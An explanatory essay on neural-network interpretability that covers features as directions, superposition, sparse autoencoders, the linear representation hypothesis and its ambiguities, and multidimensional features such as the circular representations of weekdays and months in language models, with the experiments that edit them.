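# Multidimensional and nonlinear features in neural networks, and what they mean for describing a network's goals

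## Features, directions and two meanings of "linear"

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called its activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their work assumes that every concept the network has learned ("this text is in French", say) has its own direction in the space of possible activations, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Multidimensional and nonlinear features do not fit this assumption. Language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Such features also affect how researchers might describe a network's goals, because the simplest description of a goal in terms of activations is a list of directions with a weight for each.

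### Activations and the residual stream

A layer that produces d numbers maps each input to a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. Large language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a running vector for each token from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer ℓ as a sum:

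h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + ... + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector. Each Attn term is what that layer's attention heads add, mostly information from other tokens, and each MLP term is what its feed-forward block adds, mostly new features computed from the token's own vector. Layers only add to the stream, so a layer can cancel something only by adding its opposite. If a token starts at (1, 0), attention adds (1, 0.5) and the MLP adds (0.6, 0.3), the stream is then (2.6, 0.8).

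Looking at the coordinates of (2.6, 0.8) one at a time may not reveal what it means. Researchers tried this with single neurons, and it worked for some, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. There is little reason to expect better results in the residual stream, because no operation there treats the individual axes specially. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the computation unchanged. Since a concept may lie at any angle to the axes, researchers look for directions.

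### Features as directions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function from some subset of inputs to one or more numbers, and calls the feature active on that subset. For example, a function that maps integer tokens to their values is a one-dimensional feature. The definition does not specify how a network stores the feature.

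The usual answer is that a network stores a feature by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the feature's value. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). A text with a "cat" value of 2 and a "happy" value of 1 then produces

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

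A dot product reads a feature back by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Reading "cat" along (1, 0) gives 2.6 instead of 2 because the "happy" vector points partly along the "cat" vector, which is called interference. A better reading vector for "cat" is (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to "happy" and returns exactly 2. For "happy", (0, 1.25) returns exactly 1.

A feature can have two directions, one for writing it into the activation and one for reading it out. Garg and colleagues separate linear representation (the activation is a sum of feature vectors) from linear accessibility (a linear function recovers the features' values). Accessibility requires each reading vector to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing vectors, but the writing vectors themselves can point in quite similar directions.

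Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. For example, three features can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If only one is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a neuron that sets negative readings to zero recovers the correct values. If two are active with value 1, they each read 0.5 instead of 1, and the third reads −1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that with m features, of which at most k are active together, on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice for linear reading, and that the true requirement is not much lower. For a nonlinear decoder, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. Since m appears only inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions if k stays fixed. Whether large language models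 use superposition is less certain than these results. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to several concepts for other reasons.

### How researchers find and test features

A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. The vector (1, −0.75) is a probe for "cat". In practice researchers don't know this vector beforehand, so they fit it to labelled examples. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may never use it, and a flexible enough probe may be computing the property itself rather than reading it from the activations. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, the 95% is very weak evidence about how the network represents the property.

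Whether a representation looks linear depends on the choice of property as well as the choice of probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while linear probes that classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" reached 99%.

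A linear probe can also detect a property that is hardly a feature of the network in its own right. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability write-ups, describes a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A probe can detect "red" in this network by adding the activations of the red-circle neuron, the red-square neuron and so on, although no single neuron represents "red".

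Interventions go further than probes by changing an activation during a run to see how the output changes. Erasure removes a property from the activation. Erasing whatever lies along the "happy" probe turns (2.6, 0.8) into (2.6, 0), which drops the "happy" reading to zero but also raises the "cat" reading from 2 to 2.6. Side effects like this make erasure experiments hard to interpret. Patching replaces part of an activation with a value from another run. For example, a researcher can copy the "happy" component from the run on a cheerful text into the run on a gloomy one. If the output turns cheerful, the network was using that component.

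Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to (2.6, 0.8) gives (4.4, 3.2), which raises "happy" from 1 to 4 and leaves "cat" at 2. Researchers often compute the steering vector as the difference between two averages, such as the mean activation on prompts the model refuses minus the mean on prompts it answers. Steering can work very well. When Anthropic researchers turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, its answers drifted towards the bridge. Steering can also be brittle. Barez and colleagues treat a success as evidence that a direction has causal influence, but not as an explanation of the behaviour.

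All these methods except the last example start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. The bridge feature came from a sparse autoencoder, which needs no such list. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z),

where the columns of D are the dictionary vectors, usually of length one, z holds their strengths, and λ sets the price of using them. With "cat" and "happy" in its dictionary, the autoencoder can write (2.6, 0.8) as 2 and 1, at a total strength of 3. But a single "happy cat" entry pointing straight at (2.6, 0.8) would need a strength of only 2.72, so the penalty favours it. Lewis Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes the same risk with coloured shapes: given enough room, a dictionary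 can memorise nine combinations of three colours and three shapes where six separate features would do. The entries of a dictionary are thus candidates for the network's features, and a researcher still has to test them.

### Two claims in one hypothesis

The idea behind these methods is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, called a representation linear if features correspond to directions, so that features with values x₁, x₂ and so on, and vectors W₁, W₂ and so on, together produce

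x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + ...

They added that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the step from features to activations is linear. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers simply assume the hypothesis to justify a linear tool.

Chris Olah, who had worked on the 2022 definition, took it apart in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a batch of informal notes from the AI company's interpretability team. An early version of the work by Engels and colleagues had prompted him. The definition, he wrote, runs together two different claims. One is that features are one-dimensional, each a single number along a single line. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which comes down to two properties:

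- Composition is addition. When two features are present, the activation is the sum of what each would contribute alone.
- Intensity is scaling. A stronger presence of a feature is the same vector made longer.

Engels and colleagues also split the hypothesis into two claims, that representations lie along one-dimensional lines and that model states are sparse sums of these representations. They dispute only the first claim. Their circles are "linear" in the sense that each sits in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space, and their paper's title refers to this part having more than one dimension. They write each feature's contribution as a matrix times a short list of numbers, V_i f_i, instead of a vector times a number, and still add the contributions together.

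Olah thinks mathematical linearity matters much more than one-dimensionality. If some features have several dimensions, most interpretability work can adapt with little change. If features do not add and scale, he expects many questions to reopen, beginning with how to think about a network's weights. A weight matrix M acts on a sum by acting on each part: M(2a + b) = 2Ma + Mb, so a researcher can ask what M does to the "cat" vector without knowing what else is in the stream. If a vector's meaning changes with its length, that question no longer has a single answer.

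The word "intensity" is imprecise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two things that a larger reading can mean. For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, a larger reading tends to mean a higher degree. For an entity, or a property that something either has or lacks, it is closer to a measure of how strong the evidence is, or of how much the property matters for predicting the next token. A larger "cat" reading, for example, may reflect stronger evidence of a cat rather than more cats or a more catlike one.

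### Rays, and a sign of continuity

Scaling constrains what a multidimensional feature can look like. Suppose a network represents compass bearings as vectors, with east at (1, 0), north at (0, 1) and north-east at (0.71, 0.71). If a vector's length represents intensity, then (1.42, 1.42) also represents north-east, but more strongly, and (0, 0) represents no bearing. Each bearing is therefore a ray from the origin, and changing the bearing means changing the angle.

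Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. One can probe for north-east, for example, or steer towards it. This is why, on Olah's account, the many successful experiments with single directions support mathematical linearity but do not show that features are one-dimensional. But north-east is no more a feature than the bearing one degree to its side, and there are infinitely many rays, so they could never all be listed as separate features.

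We still need a way to tell a true multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that happen to be active together. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that the space between the named days also has meaning. We would have no reason to expect that placement if the weekdays were seven unrelated directions.

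He offered all this tentatively, and doubted that any of the definitions would last. He also pointed out that neighbouring points on a curve are nearly parallel, which makes them hard to tell apart. In the compass example, projecting onto the north direction gives 1 for north and 0.98 for a bearing ten degrees away. A network that needs to distinguish the two may bend the curve into further dimensions, so what looks like noise around a circle may in fact help it separate nearby bearings.

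One can't tell from a picture alone whether a circle obeys the scaling rule. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between presence-coding features, which let a linear classifier detect whether some property holds, and value-coding features, which let a linear function recover a quantity such as a map coordinate or the cosine of an angle. A network that stores the cosine and sine of an angle as two values will also produce a circle. Doubling the point (0.71, 0.71), which represents north-east, then gives a cosine of 1.42, which no angle has, rather than a more intense north-east. To tell the two cases apart, one has to see how later layers respond to a longer vector.

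### Some concepts or all of them

The hypothesis is also ambiguous about how much of a network it covers. Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes a weak form, in which some or many features are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. He considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Finding more directions does not establish the strong form, because a method that searches for directions will find them whatever else the network contains.

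If the strong form is true and each direction has a single meaning a person can understand, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. One could then, in principle, check each entry for danger. Smith doubts this for two reasons unrelated to circular features. First, a direction might act like a loop counter in a program, which makes no sense apart from the procedure that uses it. Second, some knowledge may have no explicit representation. A chess network might move its knights correctly through a collection of circuits and heuristics, without any feature for the rule.

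Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute. It claims only that some features are linear, so any counterexample can be dismissed as a feature it doesn't cover. They propose that a claim of linearity should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and should state whether it concerns what a linear function can read or what the network uses. This seems right, and it makes "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" a poor question to start with.

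Smith's distinction concerns how many features are directions, while Olah's concerns what makes a representation linear, so the same finding can affect them differently. A circle in a plane is a counterexample to the strong form because no single direction captures it. It needs more than one dimension, but it can still keep both addition and scaling. A magnitude code departs further from linearity. In onion representations, for example, small recurrent networks use a token's scale to mark its position in a sequence, so a longer vector means something different, not a more intense version of the same feature.

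### Writing a goal as a weighted sum

Suppose that features were all single directions, and that a researcher wanted to write down what a network is trying to bring about. The natural form would be a linear goal description:

goal score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ...

Each f is the reading along one feature direction, and each w is a weight, positive for what the network favours and negative for what it avoids. For example, an assistant might have a weight of 3 on "the question is answered" and −2 on "the user is upset". A blunt reply with readings of 2 and 1 scores 4. A gentler, less complete reply with readings of 1.5 and 0 scores 4.5, so it ranks higher. An analyst could try to summarise what a network pursues with a sum like this, but the linear representation hypothesis does not imply that any network stores its goals this way, or that it has goals at all.

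The sum treats each feature as a single number, with a larger number meaning more of the feature. If "the user is upset" has the value 2, the user may be very upset, or the network may only have strong evidence that the user is upset, and the score is the same in both cases. With a compass bearing, the analyst has to choose which numbers to weight. A weighted sum of the two coordinates only measures position along one direction, up to a constant factor, and there are infinitely many directions to choose from. The problem is worse with a magnitude code, because a fixed weight would give the same token different scores depending on its position in the sequence.

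## When a feature cannot be split into single directions

An analyst can fairly describe a two-dimensional feature as two ordinary features, each with its own direction, only if the two coordinates mean something separately. For a position on a map they arguably do, since latitude and longitude are different facts about a place. A circle of weekdays also needs two coordinates, but Tuesday's horizontal position on the circle is not a fact about Tuesday, and rotating the axes would give another pair that is just as arbitrary. Engels and colleagues turned this intuition into a definition that researchers can check against data.

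### Reducible and irreducible features

Take a feature f whose values have d dimensions. Every input on which f is active gives one point, so a large body of text gives a cloud of points with some distribution p. An analyst may rotate the cloud, shift it, and then cut the list of coordinates in two:

Rf + c = (a, b)

R is a matrix that can rotate and reflect the cloud but not stretch it, c is a fixed shift, a holds the first k coordinates and b holds the rest. The feature is reducible if some choice of R, c and k meets at least one of two conditions.

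- It is separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The two parts are statistically independent, so knowing a is no help in guessing b.
- It is a mixture: p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. The symbol δ(b) stands for a spike at b = 0. On a share w of the inputs, then, b is zero and only a varies. The two parts of the mixture must not overlap.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition. The first condition excludes separable features, whose parts often occur together but describe different things, such as latitude and longitude. The second excludes mixtures of features that are active one at a time, such as a code for the language of the current token in which each language has its own axis.

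Both conditions depend on the distribution of the data. Latitude and longitude are the standard example of a separable feature, but strictly speaking they are not quite separable. They are independent only if the places in the text are spread suitably over the globe, and real cities are not spread that way. For example, at a longitude in the middle of the Pacific, there are cities at very few latitudes.

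The ban on stretching also matters when feature vectors are not perpendicular. If the values of the earlier "cat" feature, with vector (1, 0), and "happy" feature, with vector (0.6, 0.8), vary independently, the list of the two values is separable. The corresponding points in activation space generally aren't, because a rotation can't make the two vectors perpendicular. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that independent component analysis, a standard statistical method for finding independent parts, allows any invertible matrix in place of R. This method could recover the two features. An analyst who works from activations and uses only rotations may mistake two features that interfere with each other for a single irreducible one. The error shrinks as the vectors approach a right angle.

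### Measuring the degree

Real activations are noisy and samples are finite, so neither condition ever holds exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced each with a number. The separability index is the least mutual information that any rotation and cut can achieve:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity tells you about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. S is low when some rotation of the axes nearly splits the feature into independent parts, and high when no rotation does.

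The ε-mixture index looks for a flat slice of the space that holds as many of the points as possible:

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

In two dimensions, each choice of v and c defines a line, and |v · f + c| is proportional to a point's distance from that line. The square root is the root mean square distance of the points from the line, on the same scale. With ε = 0.1, M is the largest share of points that any line can have within a tenth of its root mean square distance. A high M means that much of the cloud lies close to one line, as in a mixture. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high S and a low M.

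S was estimated in two dimensions by rescaling the cloud, sorting its points into a 40 by 40 grid, and computing the mutual information at each of 1,000 angles. M was estimated by gradient descent, after smoothing the hard cut-off at the edge of the band so that it had a usable slope.

### Four shapes

Suppose a feature's two coordinates follow a joint normal distribution, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. Their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.74 bits. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates with variances 1.8 and 0.2 and no correlation. Because the new coordinates are jointly normal, having no correlation makes them independent, so S is 0 and the feature is separable. The mixture index would not have shown this, because the best line runs through the centre and captures only 8% of the points, which is a low score.

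If the cloud is perfectly round, every rotation gives independent coordinates. *Introduction to Machine Learning* gives this as the reason independent component analysis allows at most one normal component, because with two, the data do not determine a unique pair of axes. A feature can therefore be reducible even when there is no fact about which two features it reduces to.

In a one-hot code for language, French tokens might lie at varying distances along the first axis and German tokens along the second. If 60% of tokens are French, the line along the French axis contains 60% of the points, so M is about 0.6. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of reading notes on this work, uses the same 60/40 split to explain the index. Adding languages raises M. With ten equally common languages, each on its own axis at a fixed strength of 1, the tenth coordinate is zero for 90% of tokens, and M is 0.9.

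Suppose a feature f = (cos θ, sin θ) is spread uniformly around a circle, with every angle θ equally likely. The averages of cos θ, sin θ and their product are all zero, so the coordinates are uncorrelated. They are still strongly dependent, because if the first is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8. Rotating the circle leaves it unchanged, so this dependence is equally strong at every angle and no choice of axes removes it.

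The circle is also not a mixture, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, a negligible share of the whole. M is still above zero because a band has some width. At ε = 0.1, a band through the centre catches 4.5% of the points, and a band near the edge, where the circle runs almost parallel to the band, catches about 22%. This share falls towards zero as ε shrinks.

**Seven points on a circle.** Now put all the weight on seven evenly spaced points, one for each day. They remain dependent at every angle: depending on the rotation, the mutual information is between 1.95 and 2.81 bits. But a line can pass through any two of the points, and those two hold 2/7 of the weight. M is therefore at least 2/7, or 0.29, however small ε becomes. (At ε = 0.1 it is exactly 2/7, as no band of that width reaches a third point.)

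Under a literal reading of the definition, this feature is reducible. Let p₁ be the two points on the line, with w = 2/7, and let p₂ be the other five. The two sets don't overlap and the first lies on a line, so the seven points are a mixture. The same argument works for any finite set of points in a plane, so even a perfect heptagon of weekdays would count as reducible, although the definition was meant to identify it as irreducible.

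The definition is written for densities, meaning clouds that spread smoothly through the space. If a line holds a positive share of the points in a smooth cloud, that is a sign that something separate is going on along the line. This test doesn't work for a handful of exact points, because each point already has a positive share. Real activations aren't exact points, since "Monday" lands in a slightly different place in each context, but tight clustering still raises M. At ε = 0.1, M is about 0.29 for seven tight clusters, 0.25 for twelve and 0.22 for a continuous circle, although all three have the same overall shape. Comparisons of M between features therefore have to account for clustering, and the yes-or-no question of whether a set of weekdays is irreducible has no useful answer without the softened version of the definition.

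### Superposition with subspaces

With irreducible features defined, Engels and colleagues restated the superposition hypothesis. The one-dimensional version writes the activation for an input t as x(t) = Σ vᵢ fᵢ(t), a sum of single numbers times nearly perpendicular vectors. The multidimensional version is

x(t) = Σ Vᵢ fᵢ(t),

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers that forms an irreducible feature, and each Vᵢ is a matrix with one column per number. For the weekdays, V would have two columns and f would be a point on the circle. "Nearly perpendicular" now applies to whole subspaces. The authors call two matrices δ-orthogonal if every unit vector in the span of one has a dot product of at most δ, in absolute value, with every unit vector in the span of the other.

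Multiplying out Vᵢ fᵢ column by column always gives a sum of the first kind, so the new hypothesis doesn't allow any activations that the old one ruled out. It adds the claim that some terms belong together in blocks that no rotation can break up, and that the units are these blocks rather than the columns. The first version of the paper also required features to be independent of one another wherever they were active together, but the published version dropped this requirement.

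A network may be able to represent fewer features if each takes up several dimensions. At least e^(Cdδ²) nearly perpendicular single vectors fit into d dimensions, where C is a constant and δ is the overlap allowed between vectors. For blocks of up to m dimensions, "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" proves a lower bound of only (1/m) e^(Cdδ²/m²), with a different constant C. If the constants were equal, a space guaranteed to fit a trillion single directions would be guaranteed to fit only about 500 planes. The paper infers that models will use several dimensions only for concepts that need them, and will pack those concepts tightly.

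That inference is weaker than it looks. The guarantee assumes that every feature takes up the maximum number of dimensions, which the paper calls the worst case. It is also only a lower bound. The upper bound hardly falls when planes replace lines. The paper acknowledges a large gap between the two bounds, so a circle may take up a great deal of a network's room or almost none.

### Searching a dictionary for clusters

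One way to find multidimensional features is to use the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, even though each of its entries is a single direction. Suppose a network has an irreducible circle and the dictionary has only two entries in the circle's plane. Both entries must then be active for almost every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With more entries, training spreads them around the circle so that only a few neighbours are active at a time. Neighbours point in similar directions, so a circle should produce a group of entries with high cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one).

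Engels and colleagues first observed this in artificial data. When they trained an autoencoder with two entries on a single circle, it had to shift the circle by a constant. Its strengths cannot be negative, so two entries alone cover only a wedge of the plane. With ten entries, the autoencoder spread them around the circle, in different places on different training runs. The researchers then used two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Clustering the entries into two groups recovered both circles almost exactly. This was an easy case, since the planes did not interfere and the researchers told the clustering algorithm how many groups to find.

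For language models the search has four steps.

1. Cluster the dictionary directions by cosine similarity. For GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the authors sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, a larger model from the French company Mistral, each dictionary had 65,536 directions, too many for the same algorithm. They linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours instead, dropped links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated every connected group as a cluster.
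2. Run text through the autoencoder with every entry outside the cluster set to zero, and skip tokens for which no entry in the cluster is active. What remains is the cluster's own contribution to the activations.
3. Project these points onto planes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular axes in order of how much the points vary along them, and the authors used the planes formed by axes 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
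4. Compute S and M in each plane, average them over the planes, and rank the clusters by S × (1 − M).

The last two steps are a shortcut, because the definition covers all rotations of the full space while the search examines at most four two-dimensional projections of it. A shape whose structure appears only in three or more dimensions at once could easily score badly.

### What the search found

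In GPT-2, researchers found three interpretable circles: days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. They found these by looking through plots of about 500 of the 1,000 clusters, and ranked the clusters afterwards to check the indices. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th out of 1,000, so the indices do rank the features people had picked out highly. The ranking depends on how the two scores are combined, since a second formula put days 8th and years 12th but months only 105th.

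According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, the typical GPT-2 cluster has an S below 0.2 and an M above 0.4, which makes it both fairly separable and fairly mixed. The weekday cluster stands out for its much higher S, which is 0.95 bits in the plane that shows the circle best. Its M in that plane is 0.475, well above the 0.29 of seven ideal points. Uneven frequencies could explain part of this gap. For example, if two days made up 40% of the weekday tokens, the line through them would already give an M of 0.40.

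The circles usually appeared in the plane of the second and third axes, because the first axis measured intensity. The circle widens along that first axis, so the whole cloud is closer to a cone than to a ring. We would expect a cone from the scaling rule in Anthropic's notes, but the shape alone doesn't show that later layers treat the radius as intensity.

In Mistral 7B, the researchers grouped the layer 8 dictionary into roughly 2,700 clusters and inspected about 2,000 of them. Days and months again formed circles, with a "weekend" region between Saturday and Sunday. They found no other clearly irreducible feature that they could interpret. The weekday cluster survived a range of similarity thresholds, though a very low threshold merged everything into one cluster and a very high one left every direction on its own.

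### Why there were so few

Engels and colleagues found only five circles, all related to the calendar, among about 2,500 inspected clusters. They did not know why there were so few, and offered four possible explanations: they had failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features have more than two dimensions, the clustering was too weak, or there are not many such features to find. The first seems plausible. Near the top of the GPT-2 ranking are clusters built around the word "such" and the letter "B", whose points partly group by the token that comes next, a pattern with no simple name.

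Researchers have since doubted the clustering step most. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that cosine similarity did not sort dictionary entries by the curved feature they belonged to, but two measures of which entries fire together did. Their comparison covered only nine entries from three known features. Engels's team had also tried a measure of joint firing and found nothing of interest.

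Two other papers give evidence of how much structure there was for cosine similarity to find. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) argues that if dictionaries had many entries along one curve, those entries would have near-identical neighbours. Few entries did, and in some language-model dictionaries between 10 and 100 had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. This counts against densely covered curves, but representing the days of the week takes only about seven entries, which can be far apart. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) repeated the clustering on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and compared the number of directions in each cluster with the number of dimensions that hold 80% of its variance. The median ratios were 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral. Ten mutually perpendicular directions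 would already have a ratio of 1.25, so the Mistral figure in particular is only mild evidence of shared low-dimensional structure.

Searches for shapes other than circles have also found candidates. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for clusters whose points fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, as they might if the model were weighing three or four possibilities. Five of the 13 candidates passed the main test, which required position within the shape to predict the next token better than any single dictionary entry. None of the three randomly assembled control clusters passed. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

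*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) replaced the standard autoencoder with one whose units can each cover several dimensions. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, when training rewarded sparsity, most units had very few dimensions, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. Without that reward, most units used all the dimensions available to them. How many multidimensional features one finds depends heavily on the tool, so the five circles are best read as a minimum and can't be used to estimate how common such features are.

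Engels and colleagues also named a deeper limit, which is that their definitions are statistical and involve no interventions. S and M describe how points are distributed over some body of text. Two properties that are statistically dependent in the text may look irreducible even if the network handles them in separate circuits. Conversely, latitude and longitude could be independent in the data while the network always uses them together, for example to work out distances.

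An appendix to the paper gives an alternative definition based on what the network does. The definition applies to a chosen set of prompts and an outcome of interest, such as which weekday the model ranks highest. A subspace qualifies if replacing the part of an activation that lies in it with the same part from any other prompt's run always produces the other run's outcome. If the smallest qualifying subspace has more than one dimension, the representation is multidimensional in a computational sense. It is reducible if the subspace can be divided into perpendicular parts so that running the network on each part alone and adding the outputs still gives the same outcome.

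This definition comes much closer to what someone describing a network's goals would need, since a goal has to affect what the network does. But the paper keeps the statistical definition as its main one, because the alternative requires prompts chosen in advance, and these aren't available when searching through thousands of unlabelled clusters. After the search found weekdays and months, suitable prompts were easy to write. For example, researchers could ask a model what day it will be two days after Monday, and then change its circular representation of the weekdays.

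## What language models do with the weekday and month circles

A language model can contain a neat circle of weekdays without using it, since later layers may read the day from some other part of the activation. To find out, Engels and colleagues gave models two kinds of question that involve moving around a cycle:

- "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is"
- "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is"

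Pairing each weekday with durations of one to seven days gives 49 questions, and pairing each month with durations of one to twelve months gives 144. The model's answer was the weekday or month with the highest logit, the score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities.

Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give (7 and 12). The dictionary search had found clear circles of days and months in GPT-2, so having the circles is evidently not enough to do the arithmetic. The two larger models failed almost completely when the same sums were written in mathematical notation, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

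Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays, 13 were exactly one day early, and of its 19 wrong months, 17 were exactly one month early. It also missed all seven questions about a duration of seven days, where the answer is the day in the question. Llama 3's weekday errors were different, as 18 of the 20 were either "Tuesday" or "Thursday".

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) put almost the same questions to three other models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95% on months and 86% on weekdays, a later version of Mistral 7B scored 85% on months and 59% on weekdays, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 70% on months and 77% on weekdays.

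### Setting the angle by hand

To edit the circle, one first has to locate it. Engels and colleagues did this with a circular probe, a linear probe that predicts a point on a circle instead of a single number. For a given layer, let x be the activation at the token for the day. The probe is the matrix P that minimises the sum, over all the prompts, of

‖PWx − circle(α)‖²

W reduces the activation to its top five PCA directions, which limits overfitting when there are only 49 prompts. P turns those five numbers into two. Each day has a number α, starting with 0 for Monday, and its target is circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Monday's target is (1, 0) and Thursday's is (−0.90, 0.43). The formula for months uses 12 instead of 7.

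Now suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is", and we want the model to carry on as if it had read "Thursday". The intervention replaces x with

x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts and α′ is the number for Thursday. P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a point on the circle back into five coordinates, and Wᵀ turns those into a full activation. (The paper's formula has x̄ in place of PWx̄, but x̄ has the wrong number of dimensions to be subtracted from a point on the circle.) The result is an average activation with Thursday's position on the circle. It contains nothing specific to Monday and nothing taken from a run on a prompt containing "Thursday", so if the answer moves from Wednesday to Saturday, the position on the circle must have caused the change.

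Averaging out the rest of the activation matters because a model may store the same information in several places. If the edit changed only the circle, traces of Monday elsewhere in the activation could still shift the answer toward the one for Monday.

The researchers ran 294 of these edits on weekdays and 1,584 on months, and measured how far each shifted the logits from the old answer towards the new one. In the early layers of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, setting the angle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a run with the new day or month. It usually worked better than patching in all five PCA directions, but that comparison is a little unfair because the five-direction patch left the rest of the original activation in place. The evidence for the circle was strongest for weekdays. The edits stopped working at around layers 15 to 17, where the model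 copies the day to the last token of the prompt and so no longer relies on the day's own token.

Engels and colleagues repeated the experiment in the plane that the dictionary search had found in layer 8 of Mistral, because the probe had been fitted to these prompts and might have found a plane that suited the task but had little to do with the circle from the search. In the dictionary's plane, the average gap between the old and new answers' logits was −2.01, where a negative number means the model now preferred the new answer. The fitted probe did slightly better, at −2.58. But when they moved both layer 8 probes to layer 6, the dictionary's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted probe gave 0.03, which is no preference for the new answer. The circle from the search thus seems to be the more stable description of what the model uses.

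The researchers also moved the point off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried radii from 0 to 2 and a hundred angles, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. They concluded that the model uses the angle to determine the day. This is consistent with each day being a ray from the centre, where a longer vector in the same direction still represents the same day. The experiment doesn't show whether the radius acts as intensity, because they recorded only the top answer, not how strongly the model preferred it.

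"Angle" here means the angle within one plane. Haim and McNamee turned the whole activation at the month's token to point in another month's average direction while keeping its length. This had little effect at any layer, although adding the difference between two months' average activations worked well through roughly the first two-thirds of each model. The sweep therefore doesn't show that only the direction of the full activation matters.

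### Small networks that add by rotating

If a model places the months on a circle, the obvious way to find the month six months after August is to rotate. The months are 30 degrees apart, so if January is at 30 degrees, August is at 240. Turning another 180 degrees for six months gives 420, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February.

Researchers already knew of small networks that work like this. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on nothing but addition modulo 113, meaning that the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It then combines the two inputs using the identity

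cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally it scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

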